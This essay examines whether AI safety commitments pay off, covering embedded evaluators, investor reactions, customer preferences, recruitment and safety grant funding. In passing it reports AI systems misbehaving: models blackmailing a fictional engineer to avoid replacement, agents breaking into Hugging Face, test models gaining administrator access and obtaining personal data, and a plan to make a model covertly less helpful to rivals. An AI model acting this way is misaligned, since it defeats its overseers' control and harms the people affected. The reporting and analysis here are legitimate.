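A moderate penalty for making a safety commitment makes the commitment more believable to investors, because only a careful developer still finds it worth making. A government could therefore improve a company's reputation with investors by penalizing it. If the penalty is heavy, no developer makes the commitment, and investors can no longer treat silence as a sign of carelessness.

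A safety commitment is less reliable if developers can give way under pressure. Suppose a careless developer's promise costs it 3, and it plans to drop the promise at the government's first complaint, after losing only 2 more. The total cost of 5 is less than the benefit of committing, so it makes the promise. A careful developer that intends to hold firm would lose 4 on the promise and 7 in contracts. That total of 11 exceeds the benefit, so it stays silent. Only the developers that don't mean the promise make it, and an investor who takes it as a good sign would mistake careless developers for careful ones.

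This arithmetic assumes developers care only about money. A company whose leaders want to avoid a disaster for its own sake might speak up even at a loss. Doing so would be strong evidence of their priorities, but it would also leave the company with less money than its rivals.

### Raising the cost of lying

The audience can sometimes make lying unprofitable. In the example above, a withdrawable promise costs a careless developer 3 and brings a benefit of 10. If the developer also faces a 30% chance of being caught and a penalty of 30, its expected cost rises from 3 to 12, which is more than the benefit. With only a 10% chance of being caught, the expected cost would be 6, and the penalty would have to exceed 70 to deter lying. Audits mainly affect the chance of detection, while laws and lawsuits affect the penalty, and each is weak without the other.

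Legal penalties are the most obvious way to make carelessness expensive. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. In one alleged incident that summer, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lawsuit like this punishes bad results, whether or not the company promised anything. Penalties for false statements about safety target the promise more directly.

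A company can also give other people power over its decisions. A promise is harder to abandon if a board committee can overrule management. Outsiders gain some influence if they can complain to that committee, but they gain more if they can force a decision, for example in court, because complaints alone leave enforcement inside the company.

Rosenstock is wary of relying on surveillance and punishment, and compares this approach to policing students who might use ChatGPT to write their essays. The teacher becomes an adversary, and the students get better at avoiding detection. Rosenstock would rather redesign the assignment so that the easiest way to do well is to learn something. For AI companies, that would mean making safe conduct profitable. But someone would still have to inspect the company, because customers and investors can only reward safe conduct if they can recognise it.

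### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outsiders "employee-like access". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators can observe a model during training, speak to employees and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments.

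The companies then had to agree on who controls the results. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express). The companies worried that trade secrets would leak to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in some of the talks.

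A week later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit model evaluator. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports a comparison with the examiners who work inside banks. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information from the organisations' reports and ask them to delay publication.

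The table lists the main terms, drawing on NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the documents quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | METR. Anthropic has no veto over findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
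| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Anthropic, which must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Apollo, but OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models must stay private |
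| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward | METR, under OpenAI's general terms on redaction and delay |

Among outside evaluators, METR has the strongest position, in its work with Anthropic. Anthropic decides what to redact, but METR can tell readers that it disagrees, so Anthropic would risk a public complaint if it used redactions to hide bad news. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has no such protection. Anthropic plans three levels of access and has put SecureBio on the lowest, where evaluators need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the current review. A favourable report from an evaluator at the lowest level is weaker evidence than one from METR, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable report.

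OpenAI has no general veto over publication, but two of its terms can work like one. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include its most capable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce will report which of its requests for access OpenAI turned down. These disclosures are valuable because readers can draw conclusions from knowing that OpenAI blocked a line of inquiry, which they could not do if the report left the subject out.

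Several critics say OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

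thezvi welcomes the pilots but notices a gap that matters more here than the missing messages. None of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers. All this could expose a false claim about a model. A broken promise about how OpenAI runs its business could easily escape notice.

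Outside evaluators need enough time as well as access. Charnock and colleagues found that they often get too little of both, and too little information, which makes their conclusions less reliable. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days investigating OpenAI on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) An inspection like that raises the chance of detection, but perhaps not by much.

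Earlier reviews give some reason for confidence in METR, because an evaluator that sometimes criticises is more informative than one that always approves. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR said publicly that an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. In 2025, METR had judged Anthropic's redactions to an earlier report justified on balance. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

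Evaluators send signals too, and may have their own reasons to distort what they report. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. But it is paying Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will evaluate its models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing.

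An evaluator who refuses payment can still have other incentives to be lenient. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from the company he is examining. The evaluator writes a kind report because he fears that a harsh one would lose him the job and any future invitation. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluation that Transluce will use to document its working conditions, would not prevent this. The standard does not cover pending job offers, allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and cannot stop a developer from using future access to pressure evaluators.

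His case is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence that any evaluator has softened a report. But a lab does have leverage over an evaluator that wants further access. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI begin in early December 2026, and the two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Transluce may well be writing its first report on OpenAI while it negotiates access for the second.

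## Do investors, customers and staff reward safety commitments?

Even a promise that outsiders can check helps a developer only if someone prefers a careful company. Anthropic's leaders say that investors, customers and staff all do. The evidence for this is strongest on recruitment and weakest on safeguards that protect people other than the customer. One such safeguard annoyed Anthropic's business clients in 2026.

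### The case that safety sells

Dario Amodei claims that businesses want models they can control. They could want this just to avoid mistakes, even if they don't care about human extinction. A business that lets an AI model edit its code or pay its invoices suffers the consequences when the model invents a fact or does something nobody asked for.

Daniela Amodei argued to Wired in December 2025 that safety helps sell AI. She said that nobody asks for a less safe product, and that a company that relies daily on a model with few errors has little reason to switch to one that scores worse. She compared Anthropic's reports on its models' faults to a carmaker's crash-test results. Footage of the crash is alarming, but buyers may trust the carmaker more when they learn that it ran the test and fixed the weakness. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had tried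 to blackmail a fictional engineer in a staged scenario to avoid being replaced.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks the main benefit is a united workforce. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, he writes that Anthropic has "perfect alignment between talent and mission and business". Its researchers get to build a very powerful technology while seeing themselves as the people careful enough to handle it. OpenAI was a research lab that had accidentally become a consumer company, and it spent the years after ChatGPT's launch divided internally and lost many people to Anthropic. Thompson sees this as one reason OpenAI lost its lead.

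When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it planned to make the model secretly less helpful to anyone using it to develop rival frontier models. The stated reason was to avoid speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, but the policy would also have hindered competitors. Anthropic soon dropped the secrecy, and Fable now openly passes such requests to an older model. Thompson believes that Anthropic's leaders are sincere about their safety reasons and that their sincerity makes those reasons so effective. He both respects and fears the result. On his account, safety helps Anthropic even if customers don't value caution, because its staff will support policies that happen to suit the business.

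### Who paid for safety before there was a product?

Safety framing probably mattered most to investors when they had little else to judge. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had supported AI safety research for years, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud, led a $580 million round in 2022. He too had given money to reduce the risks of AI. Anthropic had no product on sale at the time, but it had founders who had helped build OpenAI's GPT-3, so even an investor with no interest in safety had a reason to invest.

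Safe Superintelligence has built its pitch around safety more completely than any other well-funded developer. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024 and said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. The company raised $1 billion within three months, reportedly at a valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion.

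Those sums show that a promise to put safety ahead of products does not always deter investors. They are weaker evidence that the promise attracted investors, because Sutskever was among the most admired researchers in the field. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, also raised $2 billion in 2025 for Thinking Machines Lab, which had no product, at a valuation of $12 billion. She emphasized safety much less. Investors valued Sutskever's company more highly, but comparing two companies cannot show whether they were paying for the safety pitch or for Sutskever.

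### Anthropic's funding against its rivals'

Anthropic raised far larger sums once it had revenue. The table uses Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025), Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025), Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

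| Date | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| November 2025 | Up to $15 billion, pledged by Microsoft and Nvidia | About $350 billion |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | $81.3 billion, from the public share offering | About $1.5 trillion |

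Adding up the amounts would double-count part of the Microsoft and Nvidia money, which arrived in the February round. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total, according to thezvi, who read its prospectus closely.

Its sales grew faster than its valuation. Annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose about 16-fold, from $5 billion in August 2025 to $81 billion at the end of October 2026. The valuation rose about 8-fold between the September 2025 round and the share offering, so it fell from roughly 37 times annualised revenue to 19 times. Sales growth is enough to explain the rise in valuation without any premium for safety, although safety may have helped to bring in the sales.

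A better case for a premium comes from late 2025, when investors valued Anthropic more highly than OpenAI relative to revenue. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* (2025) put projected revenue for the year at $7 billion for Anthropic and $20 billion for OpenAI. Investors valued Anthropic at about $350 billion, or $50 per dollar of revenue, and OpenAI at about $500 billion, or $25 per dollar. But Anthropic expected to make a profit in 2028, while OpenAI forecast an operating loss of $74 billion that year, so an investor who cared only about money could have preferred Anthropic.

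Investors have not made caution a condition of funding, and developers that stress safety less have raised sums comparable to Anthropic's. By December 2025, OpenAI had collected $58 billion against Anthropic's $27.3 billion. According to Your AI Reference (2026), OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic has not raised as much in any private round. SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reports that SpaceX raised $75 billion at first and $85.7 billion once its banks had used their option to sell extra shares. Its investors were also buying a rocket launch and satellite internet business. Google can pay for much of its AI work from advertising, and it announced plans to raise $80 billion for more of it.

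Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic when its safety record looked worse to outsiders. SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. The blog post *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the company gained more than $900 billion in value while the lower grades were in effect. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development, twelve days after closing a funding round that valued it at $380 billion. The next round valued it at two and a half times as much.

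If investors had been paying a large premium for that pledge, the price should have fallen when Anthropic withdrew it, but revenue growth would have made any fall hard to detect. Investors may also never have paid much for the pledge because they doubted that Anthropic would stop work when a rival was ahead. The writer at Tech Trenches, who is very critical of the company, lists these dates together but declines to claim that the money caused the change.

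### What Anthropic told its shareholders

A company can be sued if its prospectus misleads investors, so a prospectus should be more reliable than an essay or interview. The State of AI, a newsletter, argues that talking about existential risk had carried few downsides for Anthropic for five years and had helped it stand out from competitors. In a prospectus, the same warning becomes a legal statement about what management thinks could go wrong.

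The length of the warnings attracted much of the attention. In the confidential draft that Reuters saw in September 2026, Anthropic used roughly 80 of the 261 pages in the main body (31%) for risks and 48 for describing the business. SpaceX had used about 38 of 277 pages (14%) for risks, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. In Anthropic's public version, filed on 26 October, risks took up 93 of 335 pages (28%), according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic's share was roughly double SpaceX's in both versions.

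A long list of risks in a share filing is poor evidence of candour, because shareholders may sue over a risk that a company left out but rarely have grounds to sue over one it described at length. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. thezvi thought Anthropic had played the danger down. He found only brief references to existential risk and thought the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. He also thought it understated how much it would sacrifice for safety, presumably because prospective shareholders would dislike reading about it.

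In one sentence of the draft, Anthropic calls building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI a collective responsibility and says it believes "the market will reward it". Elsewhere, it lists a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing" among its main advantages, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

Wang and Soni also report that Anthropic described the returns on its safety investment as unclear and the work as "resource-intensive", competing with computing power and salaries for limited funds. It linked its revenue to the release of new models and said that staying at the frontier inherently involved continuous releases. It had also delayed training a new base model for more than a month to improve protection against theft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*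 (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. The founders keep control partly so that they can put the mission first. Anthropic told investors that the founders' decisions might conflict with its financial interests even in the long term, so it does not assume that safety always pays.

These statements are compatible, because the market might reward only some safety work, or reward it too late to help a company that has fallen behind. But an investor who read only the sentence about the market would have a more optimistic view of the business than the rest of the document supports.

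Anthropic did not disclose how much money it spends on safety research, but it had said in September that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. The share was 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves, Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it classed work that contributed equally to safety and capability as capability work.

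One week's computing is a crude measure of effort. Some safety research, such as reading a model's answers or writing policy, needs little computing power, while training a large model needs a great deal. If safety and capability reinforce each other, Anthropic may also count much of the valuable work as capability. Even so, the 6% figure suggests that the company expects most of the return on its research computing to come from more capable models.

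### How investors took the warnings

Investors who had just read that AI could cause human extinction bought more shares than Anthropic had first planned to sell. Anthropic increased the offering by about 19% to 980 million shares and priced them at $83, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. Before the market opened on 19 November, the first day of trading, Dario Amodei spoke about safety and the "gigantic difference" it would make to how AI turns out, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The shares closed that day at $97.17, but had slipped to around $86 by one afternoon the following week.

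Some reports had put the likely valuation as high as $2 trillion. The lower valuation does not show that the warnings hurt, because technology shares had come under pressure in the preceding weeks and investors had doubts about Anthropic's growth. Strong demand does not show that the warnings helped, either.

Human extinction is the gravest risk that Anthropic warns about, but it might not affect the company's share price. Even investors who believe in the risk have little financial reason to price it in, because they would die with everyone else whatever shares they held. thezvi makes the same point about choosing between Anthropic's shares and its bonds, which would perform identically if AI killed everybody.

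Investors have every reason to price in failures short of an existential catastrophe. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate issue was what misbehaving models meant for Anthropic's ability to grow (*Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes similarly wanted investors to think less about rogue AI from science fiction and more about lawsuits, security costs, slower releases and lost trust among business customers. Byron Deeter, whose firm Bessemer Venture Partners had invested in Anthropic, played down the draft filing's warnings on television but praised the company for disclosing problems earlier than companies usually do. Deeter had money at stake, so his praise is not independent evidence that investors value candour.

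### Are customers buying safety or capability?

The rival explanation for Anthropic's success is that Claude is good at things businesses will pay for, especially programming, and the company's caution is incidental. Anthropic's growth fits this account well. It had more than 950 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2025, and more than 11,900 a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. They were using the product far more, and few companies would increase their spending that much because they admired a supplier's safety policy.

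Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) put Anthropic's share of business use in 2025 at 32%, against 25% for OpenAI and 20% for Google. OpenAI had held 50% in 2023. The site attributed the reversal to particular Claude releases, their strength in coding, where Anthropic had a 42% share, and a preference for closed-source models. The market shares deserve some caution because they come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. But an investor in a company known for safety had reason to credit safety, and coding ability still got most of the credit.

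The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that two clients, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. If one of them is SpaceX, which owns xAI, then one of Anthropic's largest customers has not made equally demanding safety commitments itself and presumably pays for what Claude can do.

Anthropic also says in its prospectus that Claude spreads through a workplace as individuals try it, find it useful and persuade their colleagues, until the whole organisation adopts it. In this account, adoption doesn't begin with a comparison of developers' safety policies. A legal or security department may review those policies before signing a large contract, and could reject a supplier it considers reckless. Safety may therefore work as a minimum standard. Customers would choose the most useful model from the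 developers they find acceptable, and caution beyond that minimum would win few additional sales. This explanation would also fit The Tech Portal's remark that Claude did well in industries with heavy compliance duties.

The summer of 2026 provides a rough test of whether customers choose Anthropic for its caution, because its reputation for caution changed much less than the quality of its models relative to the competition. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after growth of roughly 140% in the second quarter, as implied by the half-year figures. thezvi blames the slowdown mainly on Claude models that users disliked and an impressive new model from OpenAI, and expected growth to recover after Anthropic released a better model. If customers chose Anthropic mainly for its caution, a few disappointing models should have mattered less. However, businesses may also use less AI in summer,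 which could explain part of the slowdown.

thezvi gives another cause, which was itself a safety measure. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 in June, it announced that it would keep users' prompts and the models' responses for 30 days to check for misuse. Business customers disliked this, because prompts can contain trade secrets or clients' personal details. Anthropic acknowledged that it could lose business if rivals offered to keep nothing, and OpenAI introduced such an offer in August.

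Less than a month later, Anthropic said it was working on an alternative, and it began introducing an early version in November. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* explains how it works. Customers still keep the data for 30 days, but on their own servers. Anthropic runs occasional 15-minute checks for signs of cyberattacks, and its automated systems alert the customer and Anthropic if they find any. Anthropic cannot read the underlying data.

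The customers preferred confidentiality, which is a kind of safety for the client, to a measure that mostly protected strangers from misuse. This preference is the weak point in the claim that the market rewards safety. Businesses may well want reliable models but not want to pay for bioweapon screening, misuse records or delayed releases, which mostly protect bystanders. In this case, competition did at least produce a design that keeps some of the protection while burdening clients less.

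Members of the public sometimes reward a company for taking a stand. In late February 2026, as Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War over surveillance and autonomous weapons became front-page news, Claude became the top free app in Apple's US store. But the app was free, and many people may have downloaded it out of curiosity about a company in the headlines. Those who downloaded it in sympathy were supporting limits on the government's use of Claude, which is different from preferring a model that is less likely to misbehave.

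Researchers could get better evidence by showing purchasing managers pairs of imaginary AI suppliers that vary at random in ability, price, error rate and published safety commitments, then asking which they would choose. If managers would pay more for a lower error rate but ignored the commitments, they would be buying reliability. If they preferred suppliers with safety commitments even when error rates were identical, Anthropic's reputation for safety would have value in itself. Evidence from real contracts would be more convincing still, because it is easy to favour safety in a survey when you aren't spending your own budget.

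### The risk of being the only one to confess

Daniela Amodei's comparison with crash tests leaves out that official programmes put different manufacturers' cars through the same collision and publish the results together. If only one carmaker released footage of its crashes, it could look more dangerous than competitors whose cars did just as badly in private tests. Likewise, a customer who reads that Claude attempted blackmail, and finds no similar report about another company's model, may conclude that the other model is safer.

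Informed buyers would suspect a developer that reports no faults, because they know that all these models come from similar training methods and are likely to have similar faults. Disclosure helps a developer's sales if enough customers think this way. With less attentive customers, the honest developer loses business to rivals that deny the danger or never look for it.

Anthropic partly solved this problem in June 2025 by testing 16 models from several developers in similar blackmail scenarios. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI also resorted to blackmail. This turned an embarrassing admission about Claude into a comparison between developers, which is closer to what crash-test programmes do, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in how its rivals perform.

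Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast after the blackmail reports, with no sign that disclosure ruined sales. The following year is weaker evidence of what happens when one company discloses alone, because OpenAI, Meta and Google also disclosed break-ins by their own models. Anthropic's public filing contained more bad news, including that four of its models had reached real computer systems during tests because a testing partner had mistakenly left internet access on. One of them gained administrator control of an outside system and obtained someone's personal data. Investors still bought the shares above the proposed price range.

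A company that is honest about its own faults can still be hurt by other companies' failures. Anthropic warned shareholders that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, even if its own models were not at fault. A careful developer therefore pays for its precautions and still shares the damage from a rival's accident, while the rival benefits from whatever public trust the careful developer has built. Both effects reduce the commercial return on safety. Anthropic may also have more to lose from a failure of its own because, as Rolfes says, safety is central to its brand. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists hostile government action among the things that could drive customers away.

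### Staff

The evidence on recruitment is better, partly because researchers can observe where people go. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. The ratio for Google DeepMind was almost eleven to one. Anthropic had also kept 80% of the staff it had hired two years earlier, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

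Reasons other than safety may also have drawn people to Anthropic. It was growing quickly and had many positions to fill, engineers liked Claude, and shares in a smaller company may have seemed likely to rise further. DeepMind's retention rate was nearly as high as Anthropic's. But OpenAI was also growing fast and making its employees rich, so money alone doesn't easily explain such a lopsided flow of staff. Together with Jan Leike's move from OpenAI over safety, the figures make it likely that Anthropic's reputation helps it recruit.

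In its prospectus, Anthropic presents devotion to its mission as a competitive advantage that attracts talented people, according to newmoney's Greek account of the filing, *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. Anthropic also points out that all seven founders are still there, which is unusual in the industry. They plan to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price. The pledge might reassure a candidate who suspects that the mission is only a slogan, though it is weaker evidence of how carefully the founders will make their money than of how they will use it.

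People who join because of a promise are also likely to notice when the company struggles to keep it. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in 2026, had joined earlier that year for Anthropic's safety reputation. The State of AI reports that he told the Wall Street Journal the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving. Losing one researcher has little direct effect on a company of about 5,300 people, but his resignation drew public attention to the worry that Anthropic's reputation was supposed to settle. Anthropic told investors that it could lose the culture it credits for much of its success if competition, rapid growth or the departure of senior people pulled it away from its mission.

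## Does the word "safety" help a researcher win grants?

A company can point to its sales when someone doubts the value of its caution, but a researcher applying for a grant usually has only a proposal and some past papers. A few words in the proposal can decide which funders will consider it. Private donors now offer far more money for "safety" than they did two years ago, but in that time the British and American governments removed the word from the names of the institutes they had founded to study AI safety.

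### Who pays for safety research

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety research, security and efforts to bring people into the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

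Much of this money goes to organisations that Coefficient Giving's staff already know or have helped to plan. Geoffrey Irving's new organisation, Resolution, received $160 million for alignment research, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has made. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, 12 days after first talking to him. He plans an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on safety. Grants like these depend on what the staff think of particular people, so the wording of a title probably matters little.

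Wording matters more in open calls for proposals, the usual route for people without such contacts. In its *Request for Proposals*, a call for technical research that closed in 2025, Coefficient Giving asked for only 300 words at first and promised a reply within about two weeks. It listed 21 preferred research areas and invited even people who had "barely thought about" them. But it warned applicants that they might have to connect their project to the danger that AI systems could develop goals nobody gave them and harm people in pursuing those goals. In AI governance, Coefficient Giving excludes research that is unlikely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks. That would rule out a good study of unfair hiring software, no matter how much its author cared about safety.

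Other funders differ in how much they offer and what they look for. The table compares some of the main funding calls from 2025 and 2026. Its sources are the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* and *Grants* pages, Tel Aviv University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI RFP*, Shapira's *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, thezvi's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* and the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*.

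| Call | Money | What applicants had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety, 2025 | About $40 million, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million | A fit with its research areas and, if asked, a link to misalignment |
| Alignment Project (UK government and partners), 2025 | Over £27 million, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million | A contribution to aligning or controlling AI |
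| Challenge Fund (UK government), 2025 | Grants of £50,000 to £200,000 | A clear path to practical impact, and research that would not happen without the grant |
| Schmidt Sciences, "trustworthy AI", 2026 | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million, over three years | Work on misalignment, on general ways to measure and correct AI behaviour, or on overseeing superhuman systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 | $20 million to $40 million in total | A fit with the priorities of its donor, Jaan Tallinn, above all preventing human extinction |
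| Lightcone Commons, first round, 2026 | About $20 million in total | Short answers on the project, the people, the logistics and the use of the money |
| Astralis Foundation, 2026 | About $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million | A way for countries other than the US and China to help make AI safer |

The latest deadline in the table was the Astralis Foundation's, on 23 October 2026. Lightcone Commons expects to finish a second round in January 2027.

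National science agencies also pay for related work, often under a name other than "safety". The US National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave $20 million to TRAILS, an institute for "trustworthy AI" at four American universities. Ventsias (2026) reports in *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* that TRAILS divided just over $515,000 among five projects in August 2026. Their subjects include safer drones, public-health training and the language people use to express trust in AI. The largest grant was $160,000. The organisers hope the results will help the winners compete for more money elsewhere.

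AI companies fund outside researchers too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a programme that runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and pays a monthly stipend. Applicants need letters of reference but no particular degree, and OpenAI gives most weight to research ability, technical judgement and the ability to get things done. OpenAI also gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project. In Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company says its money does not influence which projects win grants.

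Private funding may grow much further. In September 2026, before Anthropic's share offering, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, forecast that AI fortunes would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). His forecast covers all giving, so safety research would get only a part. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' value. Tallinn's funding is an early example, since he is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. If AI shares fell sharply, safety researchers could lose funding for reasons unrelated to their work.

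### How much does the label help?

Funding calls reserved for safety research give unusual projects a chance they might not get elsewhere. The Alignment Project funded Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules, incentives and information shape behaviour. They want to apply those ideas to overseeing AI. In a general machine-learning competition, they might have had to justify applying as economists.

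It is harder to say whether safety applicants face less competition. Coefficient Giving says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a shortage of its own staff is what mainly limits its expansion. That should help a capable newcomer, but Coefficient Giving also expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones, and does not give a success rate.

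The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Reviewers invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 of them. At most 7.5% of all applicants therefore won a grant, compared with 59% of those invited to submit full proposals.

A success rate below 8% gives little support to the idea that safety funding is easy to get. It also doesn't show whether safety funding is easier or harder to get than general machine-learning funding, because a short first application takes little effort and may attract many weak entries. A fair comparison would need a machine-learning call with a similar first stage.

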